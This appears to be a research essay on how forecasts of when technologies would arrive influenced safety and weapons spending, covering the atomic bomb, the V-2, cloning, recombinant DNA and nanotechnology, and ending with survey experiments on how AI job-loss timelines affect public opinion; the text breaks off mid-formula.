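*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that the memorandum's estimate of the critical mass was far too low but its analysis was fundamentally sound. The estimate depended on how readily fast neutrons cause fission, which had not been measured. In the formula, the critical mass varies with the inverse cube of that quantity, so using twice the true value makes the answer eight times too small. The true critical mass for a bare sphere is close to 50 kilograms, but the error did not overturn the main conclusion. Officials needed to know whether an aircraft could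 carry the bomb and whether a factory could separate the uranium during the war. An aircraft could easily carry 50 kilograms, whereas earlier estimates of tons had made both tasks look hopeless.

Frisch and Peierls also used lead time to argue for starting at once. In the non-technical part of the memorandum, they wrote that separating the uranium would take several months at best, so Britain would be too late if it waited until it knew that Germany had a bomb. They had no information that Germany was working on one, but they reasoned that the relevant theory was already in print and that German scientists could have had the same idea.

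Frisch and Peierls mostly recommended spending on weapons. They thought no shelter would be effective on a large scale and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another. As a safety measure, they also proposed squads with radiation instruments, who would work in lead-armoured vehicles and keep people out of contaminated areas. Nobody knew how much radiation a person could safely receive, so they called for urgent biological research. The squads would have been useful against a German bomb whether or not Britain built its own.

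### How quickly Britain and America acted

In the spring of 1940, the British government set up a committee of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea of an atomic bomb. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They now thought that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that industry could have the material for the first bomb ready by the end of 1943. They asked for the highest priority, but noted that the government would not need to spend really large sums until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the plant.

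Churchill approved the work at the end of August 1941. His adviser Frederick Lindemann, who had told him in 1939 that a bomb was unlikely, now supported it. Hankey, by then a minister, chaired a panel that reviewed the report. The panel thought the report's estimate of two years was too optimistic and allowed for as many as five.

The estimate reached Washington by two routes. Britain had sent the report to Briggs, but the physicist Mark Oliphant, visiting that summer, found that Briggs had left it unread in a safe. The other copy went through an American liaison office in London to Vannevar Bush, who ran US wartime research. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* records that Bush received a draft in July, days after a disappointing report from the National Academy of Sciences. He and his colleague James Conant strengthened the uranium committee and asked the Academy for a new review,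 partly to check the British figures. In October Roosevelt told Bush to speed up the research, and in 1942 he approved production plants.

In the new review, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) concluded on 6 November that fission explosives might dominate military action within a few years. The British calculation was not the only influence. The Academy's committee also cited progress in separating isotopes as a reason for urgency, Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, and American physicists had discovered plutonium, a second possible bomb material. Still, Bush had the MAUD draft in July, before he acted, and he responded to its estimate by ordering a check of the results.

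The MAUD Committee's date was too early. The first test came in July 1945, about a year and a half after the date the Committee had given for the uranium, and it used plutonium, which the Committee had dismissed. The American project cost about $2 billion, roughly a hundred times the £5 million estimate for the separation plant, although the $2 billion covered much more than one plant. Badash and colleagues suggest that history might have been different if anyone had known the final cost. An earlier Academy committee under the physicist Arthur Compton had correctly expected no bomb before 1945, but it influenced Bush much less than the MAUD Committee did. The British had a specific design and production plan, and their date fell within the war that officials expected to fight.

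### The German army's decision

In a February 1942 report for the army's weapons office, German researchers estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive, a range that includes the MAUD Committee's figure. By then the army was already withdrawing from the work. In December 1941, as the advance on Moscow was failing, Erich Schumann, who directed army research, told the heads of the participating institutes that he could justify further support only if it would bring a usable result in the foreseeable future. Officers judged that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and in 1942 the army handed control of most of the work to a civilian research council.

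Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the project, met the armaments minister Albert Speer in June 1942. In his memoirs, Speer recalled being told that production would take at least two years even with full support, and being surprised by how little money the physicists wanted. He wrote that he gave up on a bomb that autumn after they told him to expect nothing for three or four years, which would have meant 1945 or 1946. The United States needed until 1945 with far greater resources, so the German estimate was, if anything, optimistic.

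Historians disagree about how much the estimate mattered. Mark Walker argues that German and American officials had similar technical information but made different decisions because they had different expectations about how long the war would last. In early 1942, German officers still expected the war to end soon, and a weapon that arrived afterwards would be useless to them. Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg deliberately discouraged the project by exaggerating its difficulties. Paul Lawrence Rose thinks Heisenberg misunderstood the physics and believed a bomb needed tons of uranium-235.

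In August 1945 British officers secretly recorded Heisenberg and other captured physicists as they heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg's first explanation implied that a bomb needed about a ton of uranium-235, and he presented a much better calculation about a week later. This supports Rose's view that he had never worked out the problem properly. It counts against Powers's view that he hid the right answer, because he should then have known it. Neither view explains very well why the army withdrew from the project, since the army's own report had an estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms and the withdrawal began before Heisenberg met Speer. Walker's account fits the sequence best, although military setbacks and shortages might have led to the same result without any estimate.

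The MAUD Committee had considered the same problem and reached the opposite conclusion. Its members argued that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon afterwards. Both Britain and Germany asked how long a bomb would take to build, but German officers saw almost no value in one that arrived after the war. Changing the German estimate by a year would have altered the decision only if the new date fell before the expected end of the war.

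### Protection against a weapon Germany did not have

The Allies didn't know what the German army had decided, and fear of a German bomb helped drive the American project and led to a small amount of safety investment. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, Compton had identified radioactive material, scattered from aircraft, as perhaps the quickest military use of fission. He thought this use was at least a year away from the first chain reaction and could not come before 1943. American officials worried that Germany might use such material against troops.

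Before the Normandy landings of 1944, American project staff sent radiation meters and photographic film to England, and the army told its doctors to report any film that fogged without explanation. This safety investment followed an estimate that overstated the danger. The Germans had no radioactive weapon, and the equipment was never needed. The mistake did little harm, and the purchase was still reasonable because the equipment cost very little and could be ready within months.

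The same overestimate of German progress had much larger consequences for weapons spending. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The American project continued at full speed because it now had factories, staff and a possible use against Japan. Fear of Germany had helped start the spending, but the spending no longer depended on it.

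### American estimates of the Soviet bomb

Before the first American test, officials were asking how long the United States would be the only country with an atomic bomb. In September 1944 Bush and Conant told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the current American position in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the Soviet Union would need about twenty. Groves had worked to put most of the world's known high-grade uranium ore under American and British control. He believed the Soviet Union had little ore of its own and that its industry was too backward to build the plants a bomb required.

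Bush and Conant relied more on the physics being available to everyone. Other scientists agreed. In *Cannot Be Kept*, a press report from October 1945, the British physiologist A. V. Hill called the idea that atomic energy could stay secret long enough to matter "complete moonshine". He gave no date, but his argument implied that a twenty-year monopoly was unlikely.

| Source | Date of estimate | Estimate |
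|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | three or four years to match the American position |
| Groves | May 1945 | about twenty years |
| Walter Carpenter, president of the chemical firm DuPont | June 1945 | at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant |
| US central intelligence | October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

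The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered a full-scale programme. Bush, Conant and Carpenter had predicted the timing fairly closely. Groves had misjudged both the Soviet uranium supply and Soviet industry. Soviet forces had seized uranium in Germany, and the Soviet government opened mines there and in Czechoslovakia. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet device copied. Intelligence analysts based their estimates largely on how long the Western projects had taken and on what they could learn about Soviet ore. They had more recent information than Bush and Conant, but the date they considered most probable was nearly four years late.

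American analysts were slow to revise their estimate that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. They repeated it in July 1949. A CIA paper dated 20 September gave the same date, three weeks after the first Soviet test, while other American officials were already examining the test's fallout.

### Estimates and international control

Bush and Conant expected the American lead to last only a few years, so they argued that the United States should offer to exchange scientific information under international inspection while it still had something to offer. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, knew of both estimates and found Groves's longer one easier to believe. He used it to support keeping the monopoly and using it in negotiations with the Soviet Union, although he may have liked the longer estimate because it suited the policy he already wanted.

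In September 1945 Stimson told President Truman that whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty to build the bomb mattered less than whether it would be a willing partner once it had one. He wanted to approach Moscow directly and soon. He thought international control was worth attempting on either timeline, because trust would be harder to build later.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, with inspections and with penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted a ban on the weapons first and rejected the penalties. By the end of 1946 the talks had effectively failed.

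Gregg Herken and other historians have argued that belief in a long monopoly made American leaders less willing to compromise. That is plausible, and a shorter official estimate might have led to an earlier or more generous American offer, but there is no evidence that it would have led to an agreement. Stalin had started his programme before the negotiations began and showed no sign of accepting foreign inspectors. Americans who expected a Soviet bomb in four years could also have concluded that the United States should build more bombs quickly.

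### Detecting the first Soviet test

The system for detecting foreign atomic tests is the clearest case of a safety investment that was ready in time. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States had any means of detecting such a test. It had none in regular operation. In January 1939 Szilard had written to Strauss about the possibility of atomic bombs, as Badash and colleagues recount. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then army chief of staff, gave the air force responsibility for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world.

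Engineers tried several detection methods during American tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948. The most dependable was to fly filter papers through the air and check them for radioactive dust. The physicist Luis Alvarez had already designed airborne equipment in 1944 to search for gases from German reactors. By 1949 weather aircraft were regularly carrying filters over the North Pacific. On 3 September, five days after the Soviet test, one of them returned to Alaska from Japan with a radioactive sample. Chemists used its composition to estimate when the explosion had happened. A panel chaired by Bush confirmed the result, and Truman announced it on 23 September.

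The official estimates would have allowed a later start. The first detection came about two years after Eisenhower's order. Allowing the same two years, a planner who accepted mid-1953 as the date could have waited until mid-1951. One who prepared for the earliest date, mid-1950, could have waited until mid-1948 and would still have missed the test. The system detected it because Strauss and Eisenhower acted earlier than the estimates required, and because engineers put a partial network into use before perfecting it. The long estimates did not prevent this investment, but they also do not explain why officials made it so early.

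Detecting the Soviet test gave officials a warning but no protection. It helped mainly because they no longer had to rely on the estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. They used the news mostly to justify more weapons. In January 1950, after a debate set off by the test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. At the end of that year he created a federal civil defence agency, and Congress gave it much less money than it asked for. The Korean War had begun by then, so historians cannot attribute the agency's creation to the test alone.

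### What one heavily studied case can prove

The history of the atomic bomb shows that a new feasibility estimate can change what a government does within months. It also shows that an inaccurate estimate can have more influence than an accurate one, since the MAUD Committee persuaded officials with a date that was too early, while Compton's correct date had little effect. This history doesn't show how often either happens.

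British, American and German physicists worked from much the same published science in 1939, so the physics cannot explain all the differences in their countries' later decisions. But the countries also differed in money, industry, leadership and exposure to bombing, so comparing them does not prove that German officers gave up because they expected the war to end soon.

The case is an especially poor guide to the size of safety budgets. Frisch and Peierls put almost all their hope in a counter-threat, and wartime governments were willing to fund a weapon on evidence that might never have persuaded them to fund protection. Because the bomb worked, the case also does not show what a government would lose by acting on equally confident proposals that fail.

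## Rockets, cloning, recombinant DNA and nanotechnology

Engineers built the atomic bomb within a few years of leading physicists doubting it, but that case alone does not show that officials should ignore expert doubt. Outcomes varied in four other cases. Germany built a long-range rocket that Churchill's scientific adviser had doubted, and a Scottish laboratory cloned a sheep twelve years after two biologists called such cloning impossible. Molecular biologists took precautions against a hazard from recombinant DNA that never appeared. British scientists advised against regulating tiny self-copying machines, which nobody has yet built.

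### The V-2 rocket

In 1939, an anonymous informant told British intelligence about military rockets and mentioned Peenemünde, on Germany's Baltic coast. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of a British history of the country's wartime air defence, intelligence staff had more urgent problems and learned almost nothing more for three years. From late 1942, agents and prisoners of war told them that Germany was testing a large rocket at Peenemünde.

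Officials then disagreed about when to raise the alarm. R. V. Jones, a physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, and his colleagues wanted to find out what the rocket could do before they warned anyone outside intelligence. Their counterparts at the War Office thought the danger was too serious to delay a warning and took the reports to the army's vice-chief. In April 1943 the military chiefs agreed to warn Churchill, and a junior minister, Duncan Sandys, took charge of an investigation.

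Sandys thought it more urgent to establish that the rocket existed and to organise a defence than to work out its design. He still had to tell other ministers how big it was, but British experts knew very little about liquid-fuelled rockets. They mostly assumed that the Germans were burning cordite, a solid propellant, so they imagined an enormous rocket. One prisoner correctly said the fuel was alcohol, but officials had no reason to trust him more than the other informants.

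| Estimate in 1943 | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|
| War Office paper, 11 April | about 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
| Sandys, 14 May | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| Sandys, 28 June | 60 to 100 tons | 2 to 8 tons of explosive |
| Scientists meeting under Stafford Cripps, November | 60 to 70 tons | 10 tons |
| The actual V-2 | nearly 13 tons | just under 1 ton |

The earliest estimate was the closest, partly by luck, since it put the rocket's length at 95 feet, about twice the true figure. Later, heavier estimates made the threat look far worse. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that a ten-ton warhead might kill 600 people, and that one rocket an hour for a month might in theory kill 108,000.

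They also made the rocket less believable. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had doubted the atomic bomb in 1939, when he was still Frederick Lindemann. On 29 June he told the Defence Committee that Germany would hardly devote its efforts to anything so unwieldy. He suspected a hoax to hide another weapon, possibly a flying bomb, because the supposed rockets at Peenemünde lay uncamouflaged in the open.

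Sandys replied that it would be absurd to stage a hoax likely to bring bombers down on a valuable research station. R. V. Jones supported him. In a report three days earlier, Jones had concluded that the rocket was certainly real, although he too greatly overestimated its weight, at 40 to 80 tons (National Archives, *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets*, 1943). He was less sure about the date. Later in the report, he wrote that German engineers would probably prefer to wait until at least the following year, but that Hitler was said to want the rocket within months (German History in Documents and Images, *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets*, 1943). The only immediate countermeasure he could see was to bomb Peenemünde.

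The committee approved the raid without settling who was right. R. V. Jones told the committee that Peenemünde was one of the two most important experimental stations in Germany, so it was worth attacking even if the rocket was a fake. The ministers also asked Sandys to investigate Cherwell's alternative, pilotless aircraft. The German air force was in fact testing a flying bomb at Peenemünde, next to the army's rockets.

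On the night of 17 August 1943, the Royal Air Force sent 597 aircraft to bomb a weapons station and lost 40. The raid killed about 735 people, most of them forced labourers. It was more a military operation than a safety investment, but the government was also preparing to protect civilians. By early autumn, officials had planned to move 100,000 people out of London and 20,000 out of Portsmouth, Gosport and Southampton. They stockpiled Morrison shelters, steel cages in which a family could sleep indoors, and arranged for five radar stations to get equipment that might detect a rocket as it rose.

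In October, Cherwell still predicted that the rocket would prove to be "a mare's nest". By then a British fuel expert named Lubbock had visited the United States and seen how to pump liquid fuel into a rocket engine. After he reported back, ten of eleven members of a technical committee agreed that a rocket of the right size could carry one to five tons for 200 miles. British experts had been imagining a bigger version of the rockets they already made. Physicists had made a similar mistake about atomic energy. The officer who took over Britain's air defences that winter recalled in a dispatch in The London Gazette that few people in authority still doubted the rocket.

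Nobody predicted the date of the V-2 attacks well, including the Germans, who had hoped to start firing at the end of 1943 or early in 1944. The first V-2 to reach London killed three people in Chiswick on 8 September 1944. The evening before, Sandys had announced that the battle of London was over and had discounted the rocket threat because Allied troops were advancing through northern France, according to *Lost In Space*, an article on a Royal Air Force site. He overlooked the Netherlands, where Germany still held territory from which the V-2 could hit Britain (Phillips, 2024, *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*).

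It is hard to say how long the raid delayed the rockets. The wartime history attributes the failure to begin attacks in early 1944 to the raid, trouble with the production plan, and the chance destruction of a Hamburg factory that made launching vehicles. After that, the main problem was that the rockets kept breaking up in flight. In trials up to mid-March 1944, German crews tried to launch 57 rockets, of which 26 took off and only four reached the target area.

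V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain, two or three for each rocket that landed there. Ministers had feared 600 deaths per rocket. The British estimate was therefore right that the rocket existed but badly wrong about its size. It still led to useful protection, because the shelters and evacuation plans suited any kind of bombardment, including the flying bombs, which Cherwell had thought more likely and which killed about 6,000 people.

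### Dolly and the cloning rules

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, a researcher replaces the nucleus of an egg or early embryo with the nucleus of a cell from the animal to be copied. In *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development*, McGrath and Solter (1984) tried this with mice by putting nuclei from embryos at successive stages into one-cell embryos. Nuclei from two-cell embryos could support several more days of development, but nuclei from four-cell and later embryos could not. They concluded that a mouse nucleus very soon loses the ability to direct the growth of a whole animal, and that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was biologically impossible.

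McGrath and Solter had good reason to be sceptical about cloning mammals. In 1981 two other researchers had reported the birth of three mice from transferred nuclei, and First and Prather note that neither McGrath and Solter nor others could repeat the result. But McGrath and Solter wrongly extended a finding about mice, and about one kind of recipient cell, to all mammals. In 1986 other researchers reported success with sheep, using unfertilised eggs as the recipient cells. When the National Bioethics Advisory Commission published *Cloning Human Beings* in 1997, scientists had been cloning sheep and cows from embryo cells for ten years. Scientists still doubted that the nucleus of an adult cell would work until Ian Wilmut's group at the Roslin Institute produced Dolly, a sheep born on 5 July 1996.

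A newspaper broke the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, on 23 February 1997. The next day, in his *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro on Cloning Technology*, President Clinton asked for a report within ninety days. A week later he barred the use of federal money to clone people and asked private researchers to hold off voluntarily. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, endorsed the voluntary pause in *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*. The Commission reported on 9 June, after 105 days. It advised Congress to ban attempts to create a cloned child, with the ban ending after three to five years unless legislators renewed it. The commissioners wrote that "time is an ally in this regard" because animal experiments would show whether the method could be made safe.

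The government could respond so quickly because it already had the people and many of the rules. Clinton had created the Commission in October 1995, and its members were working on other subjects when the news broke, according to a White House background page. Congress had cut off nearly all federal money for research on human embryos. Ethics committees reviewed experiments on people at institutions with federal funding, and a 1992 law required fertility clinics to report their success rates. Officials had adopted these measures for other reasons, and none clearly prohibited a privately funded attempt to clone someone.

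Legislators in Congress and about a dozen states introduced bills almost at once. California passed a ban within the year, and in January 1998 nineteen European countries signed a protocol against cloning people. Clinton sent Congress a bill on the day the Commission reported, but Congress didn't pass it. Counting bills and official reports would therefore overstate how much the United States did.

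Britain and Germany passed laws restricting human cloning in 1990, before Dolly was born, although few scientists then thought anyone could clone a mammal from an adult cell. That doubt seems to have affected how the British law was worded. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Dolly's method skips fertilisation, and as Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* explains, people had not thought the method possible in 1990.

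An anti-abortion group used the gap to challenge the government. In November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), the High Court held that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, which left them unregulated. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. In January 2002, the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 February 2002 vol 380 c969W* (2002). Progress Educational Trust's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law* quotes Lord Phillips, one of the judges, as saying that Parliament would certainly have included the technique if it had known about it in 1990. The dispute ended in March 2003, when the House of Lords ruled for the government in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003).

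The mistaken belief therefore left Britain with sixteen months of legal uncertainty, but waiting appears to have done little other harm. Nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned child. A government could cut off funding in a week and pass a short criminal law in three weeks, while anyone who wanted to clone a person still had years of difficult work ahead. Officials can wait for a demonstration when putting protections in place takes much less time than getting from the demonstration to harm. Britain could not wait in this way for the V-2, because the first rocket to land on London was already an attack.

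### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1973, researchers in California joined pieces of DNA from different sources and copied them inside bacteria. Molecular biologists took precautions the next year, although there was no sign that the technique had hurt anyone. Since it already worked, the uncertainty was about how hazardous it was rather than when it would arrive. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance, or carry genes from tumour viruses into people.

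In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other inserted DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied, although nobody could have forced them to.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments could be done in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to keep postponing a few of the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main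 American funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines for the researchers it funded.

Nobody at Asilomar could say how likely an accident was. The pause had option value, provided somebody used the time to learn about the danger, because laboratories could run the postponed experiments later but nobody could recall an organism that had escaped and was multiplying. Specialists in infectious disease did use the time to review the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and by 1977 they had concluded that it was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

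The total setback to research is hard to estimate. The pause delayed a narrow set of experiments for about seven months, and the guidelines probably set research back more. Scientists at Asilomar had hoped to have suitably weakened bacteria within weeks, but producing and approving a strain took well over a year. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. Two years later a Harvard group looking for the human insulin gene took its experiment to a high-security British laboratory to satisfy the rules, but found at the end that it had copied the rat gene by mistake.

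Even so, the field moved quickly. In 1978 Genentech and its academic partners announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria, using a synthetic gene that the guidelines treated more leniently. American regulators approved the product in 1982. The precautions delayed some groups by months, or perhaps a year or two, and gave an advantage to people who found a way around them.

The NIH could easily undo the guidelines because they were grant conditions. A standing committee reviewed them and could lower the precautions for one class of experiment at a time. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have put controls into law, and if one had passed, relaxing the rules might have needed another act. The people under the rules also wanted them loosened and were producing the evidence that would justify it, whereas a rule that stops the research that could show it to be unnecessary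 is much harder to remove.

James Watson signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. He was right that the hazard was much smaller than the signatories had feared, so the rules probably prevented few accidents. But the signatories did not know that in 1974, and researchers learned it partly from work they did under the rules.

### Self-replicating machines and nanoparticles

Nanotechnology means making and using materials and devices at a scale of roughly a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a possible accident in which microscopic machines copy themselves until they have turned the living world into "grey goo". By 2003 the idea was in the British headlines. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering set up a working group to study nanotechnology. One of its members recalled in Physics World that remarks by the Prince of Wales had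 led to talk of "impending doom".

The working group first consulted specialists. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports on a workshop where many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some were more worried that nanotubes and other very small particles might harm people's health in unpredictable ways. In its final report of July 2004, the working group judged self-replicating nanorobots too remote to regulate. But it called for immediate research on nanoparticles and for rules to control exposure to them, as the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) summarises.

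The working group therefore gave different advice about two hazards that the public called by the same name, nanotechnology. A minister who asked only how far away dangerous nanotechnology was could have been told either "now" or "perhaps never". The British government accepted the advice, but that didn't guarantee funding for the research. In 2007 the government's own science advisers criticised it for slow progress on the research on health and environmental effects that the working group had called urgent.

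More than twenty years later, nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine of the kind people feared. This is only weak evidence that the working group was right. Suppose one expert in 2004 had put the chance of such a machine by 2026 at 1% and another at 20%. The first would have given a 99% chance that no such machine would be built, and the second 80%, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by only 55% to 45%. The outcome is much stronger evidence against anyone who thought the machines were likely.

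Waiting also left time for protection, as far as anyone can tell. An engineer trying to build a self-copying machine would first have to solve many smaller problems, and some of the solutions would probably become public. The decision not to regulate was easy to reverse in 2004 and remains so as long as somebody watches for those earlier steps.

### Why lists of wrong predictions mislead

Writers who want to show that experts are too cautious often list famous errors, especially Rutherford's "moonshine", and McGrath and Solter's "biologically impossible" would fit there too. These lists include only doubts about technologies that later worked. Hardly anyone remembers the physicists who in 1951 dismissed President Perón's claim that a laboratory in Argentina had achieved controlled fusion, because their doubts were correct.

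Suppose experts assess 200 proposed technologies. They expect 100 of them to arrive within twenty years and doubt that the other 100 will.

| | Arrived within 20 years | Did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Experts doubted it | 5 | 95 |
| Experts expected it | 30 | 70 |

Suppose experts doubt 100 technologies, of which 5 arrive, and expect 100 others, of which 30 arrive. A book of famous errors about the impossible would include only the 5 doubted technologies that arrived, so its readers would see experts fail every time. A historian who studied all 35 successful technologies would find that experts had doubted one in seven. An official who has just heard an expert express doubt needs to know how often doubted technologies arrive, which is 5% of the time. The doubt is informative because expected technologies arrive six times as often.

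The lists also leave out the conditions that experts attached to their claims. Rutherford was talking about existing methods, and McGrath and Solter about *simple* nuclear transfer. Phillips writes that Cherwell vehemently called the German rocket a scientific impossibility. But according to the wartime history, Cherwell doubted that Germany would pursue so unwieldy a weapon, and his objections assumed a rocket of about sixty tons. Germany never built one that size, so he was partly right, though he was wrong to expect no rocket at all.

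If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm afterwards. Critics may well be right that the fear of recombinant DNA was needless, but the lack of accidents can't prove it, because scientists worked under strict precautions during the years when they knew least.

A fair sample would start from forecasts rather than outcomes. A researcher could take every new weapon that a wartime defence committee discussed, or every technology that a standing advisory body assessed in a given decade, and find out what became of each. For each forecast, the researcher would need to record the event, the deadline, the method the expert had in mind and how strongly the expert doubted it, preferably with help from someone who didn't know the outcome. Forecasts whose deadlines had not yet passed would need a separate category. To learn about safety investment, the researcher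 would also need to record what officials did after each forecast and what it cost, including protection that was never needed.

Such a study would be laborious, because archives usually hold far more records of projects that went ahead than of proposals that officials quickly rejected. It would also have to be large. If five out of 100 doubted technologies arrived, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In the earlier example with a six-year lead time, the official should act when the chance of early arrival exceeds about 6%, so even 100 well-documented cases might not be enough to decide whether to spend the money.

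## Experiments on whether forecasts change minds

Even a fair sample of past forecasts could not show what officials would have done if they had heard a different one. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to hear different forecasts. The most direct such test used forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but it asked members of the public about their jobs and did not test how officials set budgets.

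### Job loss in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about "transformative AI", according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for the second and 2060 for the third. The control group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry about job loss, and said whether they supported job retraining, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more money for AI research.

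According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), bringing the forecast date closer generally did not make people more worried about losing their jobs or more supportive of retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, they found a modest rise in concern about unemployment caused by technology, but no change in policy views.

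The university's press release is less consistent, saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious but also that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than an imminent date. The result may also be due to chance, because a significant result in one group but not in the other two is weak evidence that the groups differ. The safest reading is that any forecast worried people a little and that the date made no clear difference.

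The experiment is evidence against the date having a large effect on support for retraining, but it could have missed an effect of three or four percentage points. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of up to about 5.6 points.

The forecasts also barely shifted people's estimates of when job losses would happen. A forecast can raise support for retraining only if readers believe the date and care about it. If few readers believed the 2026 date, their policy views would have stayed the same even if a date they did believe would have changed them. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about whether people believe such forecasts, and much weaker evidence about whether believing one changes the policies they want. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible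 people found the forecasts, and that a single survey cannot track changes in views over time.

Many participants may have doubted that such AI would ever arrive, which would give them little reason to care whether a forecast said 2026 or 2030. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024. Only 28% thought AI would lead to machines that could do every kind of job as well as people, and most of those expected it to take more than 20 years. Yet 34% of respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, which suggests that many had not thought the subject through. Swedes may differ from Americans, however.

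People who know the field can be just as hard to persuade with a short text. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. The readings did not significantly change their beliefs.

### Describing the harm

*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) reports an experiment in which Americans and Germans received scientific findings about automation's likely effects on the labour market. The information reduced their worries, and the size of the reduction depended on what they had believed beforehand.

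Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested three invented political statements on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Their discussion paper, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, has not been peer reviewed. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

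| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

These effects are modest, and Menon and Zhang might have missed some of them because their sample was smaller. The statements both described harm and promised policies, so it is unclear which part people responded to. Still, the results fit the idea that people's views on policy depend more on what they think a technology will do to them than on when they think it will arrive.

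Wanting the government to act did not make people more willing to act themselves. Battiston and colleagues offered everyone a choice of real online petitions. About 43% said they would sign one, but only around 3% did. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement also lowered stated willingness to sign by about three points, so the balanced statement increased support for intervention but made people less willing to petition for it. Even if an early date had changed opinions in Menon and Zhang's survey, it might not have changed what anyone did.

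### How officials read a range

Officials who control or advise on budgets might respond to forecasts differently from the public. The closest evidence comes from development aid, where Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people at workshops, on video calls and at the headquarters of two development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, whom senior officials often rely on to read the research.

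Participants first divided their probability among possible effects of a programme, such as cash payments intended to raise school enrolment. They then saw new results and divided it again. Vivalt and Coville compared the change with what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, would recommend. If the old belief and the new evidence both follow bell curves, a person should move a fraction k of the way from the old estimate to the new one, where

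k = (variance of old belief) / (variance of old belief + variance of new evidence).

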